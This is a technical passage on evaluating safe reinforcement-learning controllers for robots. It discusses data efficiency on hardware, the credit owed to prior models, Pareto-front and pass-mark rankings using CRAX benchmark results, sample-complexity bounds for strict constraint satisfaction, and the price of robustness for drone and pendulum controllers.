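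Even seconds of operation leave out the time between episodes, so on hardware the number of episodes can matter more than the number of steps. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) trains a simulated drone for 250,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or about 3.5 hours of flight. Its episodes last at most 100 steps, so training takes at least 2,500 episodes. If someone had to spend a minute repositioning a physical drone before each one, the resets would take about 42 hours.

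Algorithms also reuse data to different degrees. With the settings in the same paper, SAC uses an average step about 250 times, because it makes two updates per step, each using 128 stored steps. PPO goes over each batch 14 times and then discards it. Reuse takes computing time but no flying time, so each step should count once, however often it is reused.

The time needed to collect demonstrations varies widely. *GCImOpt* (2026) used an optimiser to compute 20,000 trajectories for a drone moving in a vertical plane in under six minutes on a laptop. A person demonstrating one flight per minute would need 333 hours to produce as many. The computed trajectories require no time on the drone, but they are only as good as the drone model used to compute them, so they are better described as prior knowledge than as data. Similarly, a policy that trains for a billion steps in simulation and then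 works on the robot immediately has used no data from the robot. A report should give both the number of simulated steps and the amount of robot data.

The content of the data matters as well as the amount. Thousands of flawless demonstrations contain little information about how violations begin. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), Zhang, Dai and colleagues partly blame a shortage of data about failures and near misses for the slow progress on safety in general-purpose robot models.

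Most learning curves leave out the data used for tuning, and this is their largest omission. In CRAX, lowering PPO's clipping limit on policy updates from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on the Push task from 25–34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS. Finding the better setting required running the others too. If an engineer tries 20 settings on a physical robot for 20 minutes each, tuning takes 6.7 hours, but the learning curve of the best setting shows only 20 minutes. A comparison is fair only if every method had the same tuning budget, and on hardware the tuning runs count toward the data a method needs.

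### Data and computing time

A method can reduce the data it needs by computing more. In a simulator that may not be worthwhile, because generating more data requires almost nothing except computing time.

Tomilin and colleagues compared SAC and PPO by giving each the same 500 million steps on four tasks. They also tested a Lagrangian version of each. Neither family was better overall. The Lagrangian SAC earned 4,988 on the Height task against 2,719 for the Lagrangian PPO, which earned more on the Goal task and with a four-legged robot under a speed limit. But SAC ran at about a third of PPO's speed. On the robot-arm task, it processed 206,000 steps per second against 621,000, so a run took 41 minutes instead of 13. On one physical arm, 500 million steps would take 116 days, so the extra 28 minutes would matter little.

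*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* shows that measuring training in hours instead of steps can reverse a ranking of algorithms. On 18 simulated tasks, SAC and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, generally needed fewer steps than PPO, but PPO often reached a good policy in less time. However, PPO collected data from 2,048 simulated robots at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each used one. The paper acknowledges this difference and describes the configurations as the ones people commonly use.

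CRAX's SAC also ran 2,048 robots in parallel, and PPO was still three times as fast per step. At those speeds, PPO would take less time than SAC only on tasks where it needs fewer than three times as many steps. The two rankings in the transfer paper also use different statistics. Its plots against steps show the mean of six seeds, while its plots against time highlight the best of the six, which favours an algorithm whose results vary widely between seeds.

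### Learning with and without a model

Yuan and colleagues used safe-control-gym in 2021 to compare GP-MPC, which starts from a model of the system, with PPO and SAC, which do not. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone along a path in a vertical plane. They measured training data in seconds of simulated time and performance by the root-mean-square distance from the target, which covered the full state for the cart, including speeds and angles, but only position for the drone.

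GP-MPC started with a model that had the correct equations but incorrect parameter values. Yuan and colleagues describe the parameters as "overestimated by 150%", which could mean 1.5 or 2.5 times the true values. 1.5 times is more likely, because Brunke and colleagues used 150% of the true values in related experiments.

Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of data. It then reached its best performance with roughly a tenth or less of the data that PPO and SAC used. Both eventually performed about as well as GP-MPC on the cart, and PPO also matched it on the drone task but needed much more data. PPO and SAC were also erratic early in training. Yuan and colleagues did not fully tune these two methods and mention that larger batches made PPO steadier, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

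Yuan and colleagues conclude that learning-based control is orders of magnitude more data-efficient than model-free reinforcement learning. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the performance target. GP-MPC needs no data to match its own untrained performance, so the ratio of data required is infinite for that target. For GP-MPC's best performance, the ratio is around ten or more. Collecting 1,000 seconds of data takes 17 minutes on a real drone, which is a long time to fly one that may crash, but under two minutes in the simulator, which runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time.

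A companion experiment on the cart measured how the share of time spent violating constraints changed with the amount of training data. It included plain PPO, PPO with a safety layer (a filter that uses a learned approximation of the constraints), GP-MPC, and a barrier-function filter that learns to correct errors in its model. GP-MPC and the barrier filter started from the same wrong model and reached their lowest violation rates with far fewer training examples than PPO with the safety layer. After training, these three satisfied the constraints about equally well. Plain PPO also improved but never matched GP-MPC or the barrier filter.

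The safety layer learns its approximation before PPO starts training. On a physical cart, the data for this preparation would belong in the total.

### Crediting prior knowledge

Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's advantage largely to its reasonable starting model. Brunke and colleagues describe safe learning control in a way that makes this explicit, as a procedure that turns prior knowledge $\mathcal{P}$ and data $\mathcal{D}$ into a policy:

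$$(\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{D}) \mapsto \pi.$$

The prior $\mathcal{P}$ contains what the designer already knows about the dynamics, the constraints and the task objective. If two methods differ in both $\mathcal{P}$ and the algorithm, comparing them can't show which difference reduced the amount of data needed. This problem also affects the result in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a method that estimates the parameters of a simple physical model needed at least 100 times fewer steps than two learning algorithms. Much of that reduction may come from knowing the form of the equations.

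This is not a flaw when the question is which controller to build, because an engineer who has a model should use it. But an engineer whose model is worse than the one in the experiment needs to know how quickly the advantage disappears as the model gets worse.

An experimenter can answer that by degrading the model in stages and plotting the data needed to reach a fixed target. For the trolley from the section on margins, the amount needed is zero over a wide range of model errors and then jumps. Suppose the true motor strength is 1, and the engineer sets $K = 1/\bar b$, where $\bar b$ is the assumed strength. The constraint holds whenever $K$ is between 0.4 and 1.6, so the controller is safe without any data as long as $\bar b$ is between 0.625 and 2.5. Outside that range, it has to learn the motor strength first.

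The range is lopsided, because assuming the motor is 2.5 times too strong is harmless here, but assuming it is 40% too weak breaks the constraint. Yuan and colleagues tested only overestimates, which could make a method look far more tolerant of bad models than it is. A harder test would also use a model with the wrong equations, for example one that leaves out a payload swinging on a cable.

An experimenter can degrade the model to see how much the controller depends on it, or remove the model to see how much it contributes. *Residual MPC* (2025) compares three controllers for a humanoid robot: MPC alone, a policy learned from scratch, and a combination in which learning corrects the MPC. By default, all three face the same rewards, commands and disturbances. Another option is to give both sides the same knowledge. PPO could first train in a simulator built from GP-MPC's wrong model, and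 the experimenter would then count only the data from the true system. If this closed the gap, GP-MPC's original advantage would have come from its model rather than from the way it learns.

Building the model may also have required data. If an engineer flew a drone for an hour to measure its inertia, that hour counts toward the first drone's total, but it becomes negligible per drone when shared across a thousand identical ones.

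### A comparison on hardware

*RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on a physical Furuta pendulum, a rod that hangs from the end of a motorised rotating arm. The controller has to swing the rod up and balance it by moving the arm, supplying an action every 20 milliseconds. Each method was limited to 200,000 steps, or 67 minutes.

TD3 learns without a model, while TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, learns a model and a policy together. PETS learns several models and plans with them. RT-HCP, the researchers' own method, starts from a frictionless physical model with approximate parameters and trains a small neural network to correct it. A reward of 300 is enough to complete the task.

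| Method | Starting model | Computing time per decision | Data to reach a reward of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-HCP | Physical equations | 36 ms | 60,000 steps (20 min) |
| TD-MPC | None | 47 ms | 100,000 steps (33 min) |
| TD3 | None | 16 ms | 160,000 steps (53 min) |
| PETS | None | 156 ms | Never |

The order fits the 2021 results, but the gaps are much smaller. RT-HCP needed 60% as much data as TD-MPC and 38% as much as TD3, and TD-MPC had roughly caught up by the end of the budget. Besides having a physical model, RT-HCP uses smaller networks and plans faster than TD-MPC, which helps on a machine that keeps running while the controller computes. Running RT-HCP without its physical equations would separate the effect of the physical model from the effect of smaller networks and faster planning.

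Computing time and data cannot always be separated on hardware. PETS, for example, predicted the pendulum's motion more accurately than TD-MPC did, but it planned so slowly that it had to commit to eight actions at a time. This delay would not exist in a simulator that pauses while the controller computes.

The evidence is limited because El Asri and colleagues trained each method with a single seed. Their confidence intervals cover ten test episodes of one policy, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if training were repeated. The reported minutes equal the number of steps times 20 milliseconds, which leaves out resets and the pauses in which RT-HCP updates its model and policy. El Asri and colleagues also don't report how often the pendulum exceeded its mechanical limits during training.

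### Data until the policy is safe

A method can reach its target reward long before it reliably respects its constraints. Data efficiency therefore needs a version for safety. If $v(t)$ is the episode violation rate after an amount $t$ of data and $p$ is the highest acceptable rate, then

$$t_{\text{safe}} = \min\{t : v(t') \le p \ \text{ for every tested } t' \ge t\}.$$

The measure requires the rate to stay below the limit on all later tests because a Lagrangian method may fall below the limit several times and rise above it again, and an untrained policy that barely moves starts below it. The measure also depends on how long training continues, since a run that stops just after the rate falls gives little evidence that the rate will stay low.

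A policy that never learns to move has $t_{\text{safe}} = 0$, so safety and reward need a joint target. Suppose learner A's violation rate falls below 1% for good after 300 minutes and learner B's after 200, while A reaches a score of 60 after 75 minutes and B after 240. Both conditions hold from 300 minutes for A and from 240 for B, so B needs less data to produce a usable drone, even though A reaches the target score about three times as fast.

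CRAX's published scores do not show how much data a method needs to satisfy the cost budget. Reward efficiency ignores cost, and cumulative violation measures the average overshoot without showing when it ended. On Height and Pathway, all four methods needed no data to satisfy the budget because the constraint was easy and none of them ever exceeded it. The 2021 plot of time in violation against data is closer to what an engineer needs, because it shows roughly when each method's violations level off.

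Measuring $t_{\text{safe}}$ on hardware can take more data than the learning itself. Under the 95% zero-failure bound, showing that fewer than 1% of episodes contain a violation takes 299 episodes without one. With one-minute flights, that is about five hours of testing for a drone that learned its task in 75 minutes, and testing ten versions from the same training run would take about 50 hours. Violations during the training flights can provide a rough estimate without extra flights, but exploration causes some of them, and the policy is still changing during training. A practical compromise is to use the training flights to choose a promising version and run the five-hour test only on that one.

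## Trading performance against safety, robustness and data

Suppose a company has three policies for the same delivery drone. The fast one earns a reward of 100 per flight at a cost of 40, the middle one earns 75 at a cost of 20, and the careful one earns 70 at a cost of 10. Each gain in reward comes with a higher cost, so the company needs a rule for trading one against the other, however precisely it measures them.

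### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons need no such rule. A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For reward $J$ and cost $J_C$, policy $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ when

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi'), \quad \text{with at least one inequality strict.}$$

The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. All three drone policies are on it. A fourth policy with a reward of 65 and a cost of 15 would not be, because the careful policy has a higher reward and a lower cost. The company could discard the fourth policy without deciding how much safety is worth.

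Dominance is less clear-cut when it is judged from measured averages. On the easiest level of Push in CRAX, FOCOPS had a reward of 64.3 and a cost of 24.4, so it dominated P3O, which had a reward of 47.7 and a cost of 26.7. It did not dominate plain PPO, which had a cost of 227.7, only because PPO's reward was 0.2 higher, at 64.5. Confidence intervals on this task are around 30% of the mean, so a sensible comparison would treat the two rewards as tied and discard PPO.

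A front drawn from trained policies can also be far from the best trade-offs the task allows. On the middle level of Goal, PPO, which has no cost constraint, earned a reward of 30.0 with a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. Removing a constraint can never lower the best achievable reward, so PPO must have missed much better policies. Improving safety requires giving up reward only when a policy is already on the true front. Otherwise, better learning can improve both reward and cost, or improve one without worsening the other. For example, tuning PPO's clipping limit more than tripled PPOLag's reward on Push and left its cost almost unchanged.

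### Four ranking rules

A weighted sum subtracts cost from reward at a fixed exchange rate $w$:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = J(\pi) - w\,J_C(\pi).$$

If each unit of cost subtracts $w$ from the score, the fast policy scores $100 - 40w$ and the careful one $70 - 10w$. The fast policy is therefore better only when $w < 1$, meaning that a unit of cost counts for less than a unit of reward. At $w = 0.5$ the fast policy scores 80 and the careful one 65, and at $w = 2$ they score 20 and 50.

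The middle policy never has the highest weighted score, because its score of $75 - 20w$ beats the fast policy only when $w$ is above 1.25 and the careful policy only when $w$ is below 0.5. Yet it is the best of the three for a customer who can accept a cost of up to 25. It never scores highest because it lies below the straight line between the other two on a plot of reward against cost. The company could reach that line by using the fast policy on a random third of flights and the careful one on the rest, which gives an average reward of 80 at an average cost of 20. That is 5 more reward than the middle policy at the same average cost, but a third of the flights then have an expected cost of 40.

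The exchange rate between reward and cost also depends on the units of reward. PPOCost, one of the CRAX baselines, subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 on every task. Its final cost was 1.0 on the easiest level of Velocity and 418.0 on the hardest level of Push. On Velocity, plain PPO had a higher reward minus cost (4,223 against 2,220), although PPOCost is trained to maximize that difference. CRAX multiplies rewards by 0.1 during training. If it does so before subtracting the cost, the effective weight is 10, which would explain the result.

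A pass mark avoids having to set an exchange rate between reward and cost. It excludes every policy whose cost is at or above the budget and ranks the rest by reward, so with a budget of 25 the middle policy wins. The drawback is that a tiny difference in cost near the budget can disqualify a policy. On the easiest level of Goal, Tomilin and colleagues count PPOLag as the winner, with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned a higher reward, 37.2, but failed with a cost of 25.1. The confidence intervals on this task are about 5% of the mean, or more than one unit of cost, so new seeds could easily reverse the result.

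Many average costs end up near the pass mark of 25 because constrained methods steer costs towards the budget. Of the 120 average costs for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO, 33 are within one unit of 25. CRPO improves the reward while its estimated cost is within the budget and reduces the cost otherwise. If the pass mark were 26 and the policies stayed the same, CRPO would be safe in 19 of 24 task settings instead of 14, and would win five instead of three. An engineer can avoid such narrow failures by training with a lower budget than the one in the test.

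The safe success rate requires neither a weight nor a budget, but it depends on how violations are spread over episodes. Suppose the fast drone completes every flight but has 800 unsafe steps on one flight in 20, for an average cost of 40. Its safe success rate is 95%. If the careful drone has 10 unsafe steps on every flight, its safe success rate is 0%, although its average cost is only 10. This ranking is appropriate if any violation ruins a delivery, but not if harm accumulates with time spent in violation.

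The area under the front compares methods that can each produce several policies, typically one per budget. For budgets from 0 to $c_{\max}$, it is

$$A = \int_0^{c_{\max}} \max\{J(\pi) : J_C(\pi) \le c\}\,dc,$$

where the reward counts as zero if no policy meets the budget $c$. With $c_{\max} = 50$, the three drone policies together give $10 \times 70 + 20 \times 75 + 10 \times 100 = 3{,}200$. Adding another measure, such as worst-case reward, turns the area into a volume.

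The choice of $c_{\max}$ can change which method ranks higher. At $c_{\max} = 50$, a method that produces only the careful policy has an area of 2,800, compared with 1,000 for a method that produces only the fast one. At $c_{\max} = 200$, the fast policy has the larger area, 16,000 compared with 13,300. Integrating only over budgets that the application might use is better. Between 15 and 35, the area for the three drone policies is 1,475, and dividing by the width of 20 gives an average reward of about 74 over that range. A fair comparison also requires the same number of trained policies from each method, since adding a policy can increase the area but cannot reduce it.

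### Safest in CRAX or most often best

Tomilin and colleagues summarise CRAX over 24 settings (eight tasks at three levels). For each method, they report the share of settings in which its cost was below 25 and its number of wins, meaning settings in which it had the highest reward of the methods with costs below 25.

| Method | Settings below the budget | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 96% | 2 |
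| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPOPID | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPOCost | 50% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 25% | 1 |
| Plain PPO | 12% | 2 |

PPOSauté adds the remaining budget to the policy's observations. Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines and note that PPOLag is the safest but fails to reach high rewards. The table supports both judgements, but the two columns make the difference between PPOLag and P3O look larger than it is.

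The first column counts narrow and large failures alike. P3O's seven failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, just over the limit of 25, while plain PPO's costs reached 1,245. The second column ignores the size of a win. P3O won the hardest level of Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk with four feet off the ground, by earning 0.1 while the other safe methods earned 0.0. Plain PPO earned 15.6 there by ignoring the constraint, so every safe method essentially failed to walk. PPO's two wins, as many as PPOLag has, came in settings where its cost happened to stay below 25.

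The comparison changes if the score reflects the size of each win. In each setting, this score is a method's reward divided by the best safe reward, or zero if the method failed the cost test. Averaged over the 24 settings in the published results, PPOLag scores 0.55 and P3O 0.58. Without the hardest level of Lift, PPOLag is slightly ahead, with 0.57 against 0.56. PPOLag was often close behind the winner, and it collected some reward on Push and Circle, where P3O failed every time. A method that narrowly fails the cost test still scores zero, so P3O would do better if such failures earned partial credit.

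### Better or only more cautious

Evaluating only one policy per method cannot show whether a method is better or only more cautious. In CRAX's comparison of SAC with PPO, the Lagrangian version of SAC finished with a cost of 5.4 on Goal and 0.4 on a speed-limit task with a four-legged robot. PPOLag used most of its cost budget of 25 on both tasks and earned more reward. SAC may have learned these tasks less well, or it might have matched PPOLag's reward if it had used as much of its budget.

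An experimenter has to compare the methods at equal cost to distinguish these explanations. Suppose method X earns 60 at a cost of 5 and method Y earns 80 at a cost of 24. The experimenter relaxes X's budget until its cost is also 24. If X then earns 90, it was the better method and had only been cautious. If it earns 70, it is worse than Y at that cost, though it may still be better at a cost of 5.

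Tomilin and colleagues did vary the budget for PPOLag, training it with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than raising it to 35 gained. Theory predicts this pattern for optimal policies. Let $R^*(d)$ be the highest expected reward with an expected cost of at most $d$. Choosing at random between the best policy for 15 and the best policy for 35, with equal probability, gives an expected cost of at most 25, so

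$$R^*(25) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R^*(15) + R^*(35)\big), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad R^*(25) - R^*(15) \ \ge\ R^*(35) - R^*(25).$$

The slope of $R^*$ at a given budget is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra reward from one more unit of budget. An engineer can compare this slope with the harm done by a unit of cost, which is easier than choosing a weight without knowing how much reward a safer policy would lose.

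Tomilin and colleagues report that PPOLag earned less reward under tighter budgets on all tasks in the sweep, which is puzzling for Height. With a budget of 25, its cost on Height was only about 6 at every level, so that policy would also have satisfied a budget of 15. Any loss of reward on Height must therefore come from what happened during training or from chance.

The sweep covers only PPOLag, so it shows how much reward PPOLag loses in exchange for safety but not whether another method would lose less. The main CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, so running every method at three budgets would take about six weeks.

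### The data cost of strict safety

Methods can also trade safety for faster learning. In CRAX, P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency of four methods, but also the most constraint violation during training.

P3O's settings may explain this. Its penalty on cost starts at 0.01 and rises by 10% per update while the policy is over budget, so it needs about 48 such updates to reach 1. Early in training, the policy can therefore explore almost as if there were no constraint. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the starting penalty on Push, the final reward was 57.1 with 0.001, 47.9 with 0.01 and 34.0 with 0.1. But the starting penalty made almost no difference on Goal, and on Reach the highest value gave the best result. The evidence for this explanation is weak because each figure comes from three seeds and they report costs only at the end of training for this experiment.

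Learning theory gives a more precise answer to a related question, which is how much more data a learner needs to satisfy a constraint exactly instead of approximately. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals. In both, the learned policy's reward must be within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Under relaxed feasibility, its expected cost may exceed the budget by up to $\epsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the budget at all. For a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the required numbers of samples grow as

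$$N_{\text{relaxed}} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{strict}} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}, \qquad \zeta = d - \min_\pi J_C(\pi),$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The relaxed bound is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The strict bound also depends on the slack $\zeta$, the gap between the budget and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. (Vaswani and colleagues state the constraint as a second reward that must reach a threshold, which is equivalent.)

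The extra factor comes from having to leave room for error. The learner's estimate of the cost is slightly wrong, so to be sure of meeting a budget of $d$ it must aim for $d - \Delta$. It could lower the expected cost by $\Delta$ by using the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes. This loses at most the same share of the maximum possible reward, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ when each step earns at most 1. Keeping the loss below $\epsilon$ therefore requires $\Delta$ to be no more than about $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. The error in the estimated cost has to be smaller than $\Delta$, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Shrinking the permitted error from $\epsilon$ to $\Delta$ thus multiplies the data by

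$$\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total cost of 100. Strict feasibility then takes about 4 times as much data if the slack is 50, 100 times as much if the slack is 10, and 10,000 times as much if the slack is 1. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth on the hardest problems.

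Their results assume a simulator that can start from any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same pattern for a learner that must run complete episodes of $H$ steps, where the ratio is $H^2/\zeta^2$. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 and a safest policy that never violates the constraint, the ratio is $(1000/25)^2 = 1{,}600$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that the factor $1/\zeta^2$ also appears when the objective is the long-run average reward.

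For problems with several constraints, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines slack as the largest margin that a single policy can leave in all of them at once. A drone that must fly above 2 metres and below 2.1 metres may therefore have very little slack, although each limit is easy to satisfy on its own.

An engineer can train with much less data by accepting less reward. In the example with a budget of 25, the engineer could train to a budget of 24 and allow an error of one unit. The final policy then satisfies the original budget, and training needs only the amount of data required when small violations are allowed. By the mixing argument, lowering the budget by one unit out of a slack of 25 loses at most 4% of the maximum reward. The factor of 1,600 applies only if the policy must also come within one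 point of the best reward for a budget of 25.

In these theorems, "strict" means that the final policy's expected cost is within the budget with high probability, so single episodes can still exceed it. The algorithm by Vaswani and colleagues picks its final policy at random from many, some of which may be over budget. The bounds also apply to the number of samples, not to violations while the learner collects them, so they don't explain why P3O violated the constraint so much during training.

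### The price of robustness

Preparing a policy for wrong models can lower its performance when the model is right. Operations researchers call this loss the price of robustness, after the title of a 2004 paper by Bertsimas and Sim. If $\pi_{\text{nom}}$ is the best policy for the nominal model $\omega_0$ and $\pi_{\text{rob}}$ is the policy designed for an uncertainty set, then

$$\text{price} = J(\pi_{\text{nom}}, \omega_0) - J(\pi_{\text{rob}}, \omega_0).$$

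For the trolley from the section on margins, robustness to motor strengths from 0.4 to 1.6 requires no loss of nominal performance, because the best gain for the nominal motor, $K = 1$, also satisfies the 0.25-metre limit over that whole range. If the motor's strength might reach some $b_{\max}$ above 1.6, the engineer has to lower the gain to $1.6/b_{\max}$. The worst deviation with the nominal motor then rises from 0.1 metres to $b_{\max}/16$ metres, which is 0.125 for $b_{\max} = 2$ and 0.2 for $b_{\max} = 3.2$. The loss in nominal performance depends mostly on how far the uncertainty set extends beyond what the nominal controller already tolerates.

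A theoretical result limits the price for small sets. Kim and Sreenath show that the nominal and worst-case values of a policy differ by at most the order of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the size of the set, measured by how far its transition probabilities can diverge from the nominal ones. It follows that

$$J(\pi_{\text{rob}}, \omega_0) \ \ge\ \min_\omega J(\pi_{\text{rob}}, \omega) \ \ge\ \min_\omega J(\pi_{\text{nom}}, \omega) \ \ge\ J(\pi_{\text{nom}}, \omega_0) - C\sqrt{\kappa}$$

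for some constant $C$. The first inequality holds because the nominal model belongs to the set, and the next because $\pi_{\text{rob}}$ has the best worst case of all policies. Quadrupling the size of the set therefore at most doubles this limit on the price. The argument assumes that training finds the best robust policy, which neural network training does not guarantee.

An experiment with a simulated drone carrying a swinging payload compared four robust training methods with plain PPO, which allows a rough estimate of the trade-off between performance and robustness. The harder test used a heavier payload, a longer cable and stronger disturbances than training did.

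| Method | Extra tracking error in training conditions | Reduction in error, harder test | Reduction in crash rate, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0.1 cm | 8.8 cm | 40 points |
| Domain randomisation | 0.3 cm | 3.6 cm | 28 points |
| RARL | 0.9 cm | 3.0 cm | 15 points |
| EPOpt | 1.6 cm | 4.3 cm | 24 points |

Methods that lost more accuracy in training conditions were not reliably more robust. EPOpt lost the most but crashed more often than domain randomisation in the harder test. RAPO, Kim and Sreenath's own method, dominated the other three. Its error was 0.1 centimetres larger than PPO's 7.5, a difference that could easily be chance, since the errors are averages over ten trials.

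On the simulated walker, RAPO sometimes outperformed PPO even at the nominal settings, which Kim and Sreenath attribute to more stable learning updates. No policy can outperform the best one for those settings, so PPO had not found it. Robust training can therefore appear not to reduce nominal performance because it also helps the agent learn, even when an ideal robust policy would perform worse than the best nominal one. RAPO does take more computing time, since each step requires simulating several models.

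RRLS cannot provide this kind of estimate because it reports average and worst scores over the whole uncertainty set, but not scores on the nominal model. Two of its five methods, domain randomisation and M2TD3, form the Pareto front for average and worst-case scores. On a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, domain randomisation scores 1.68 on average and 0.52 in the worst case. Both dominate TD3, which trained only on the nominal model.

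The fifth method, NR-MDP, shows that robust training can also lower performance without improving robustness. It trains against an adversary that interferes with the policy's actions, and it scored −0.58 both on average and in the worst case, worse than TD3. Without the very noisy humanoid results, it still scored below TD3, with −0.52 on average and −0.18 in the worst case. The tests changed masses and friction instead of actions, so NR-MDP was trained for a different kind of disturbance.

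### One score or a profile

Someone eventually has to choose one policy, and combining the measures into a single score makes that choice explicit. Automatic tuning also needs one number to maximise. If researchers fix the formula before seeing the results, they cannot later emphasise whichever measure favours their method.

When methods are compared on several separate measures, one seldom dominates, meaning that it is ahead on all of them. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance decides independently which one is ahead on each of $k$ measures. The probability that one dominates the other is $2 \times (1/2)^k$, which is 50% for two measures and about 3% for six.

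The case for a profile is that people who face different risks need different weights, as PPOLag and P3O show.

| Measure | PPOLag | P3O |
|---|---|---|
| Settings below the cost budget | 96% | 71% |
| Wins | 2 | 8 |
| Average share of the best safe reward | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Mean reward efficiency, easiest level | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Violation during training, easiest level | Less on most tasks that had any | More on most tasks that had any |

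Someone who trains in a simulator can ignore the last row and may prefer P3O, perhaps with a slightly lower training budget to avoid its narrow failures. For someone who trains on a physical robot, the last row may outweigh all the others. A score that averages the rows would weight them wrongly for at least one of these users, and neither could recover the figures they need from it.

Some applications need a longer profile of measures. In their survey of contact-rich robot tasks, such as grinding and inserting parts, Zhang and colleagues call for standardised measures of force and violations. They argue that a practical definition of safety should limit the contact force's size, rate of change and impulse (force accumulated over time), with separate limits for fragile surfaces. A single violation count for all three limits would be of little use, because a short, hard knock and a long, gentle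 push can have the same impulse but do very different damage.

At minimum, a report on a constrained controller needs the violation rate and severity for each constraint, and the numbers of seeds and test episodes used to measure them. It also needs the reward or safe success rate at two or three cost budgets, so that readers can compare methods at the same budget. To show robustness, it needs the nominal result and the worst result found over a stated uncertainty set. For learned policies, it should also include the amount of data used and the total violation while collecting it.

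Combining the measurements into a single score can be the last step. The drone company could first exclude any policy whose upper confidence bound on collisions is too high, since faster delivery doesn't make up for hitting people. It could then rank the remaining policies by a weighted sum of delivery time, energy use and motor wear, all of which it can convert into money. If it published the profile along with the weights, a customer with more expensive motors could recalculate the ranking.
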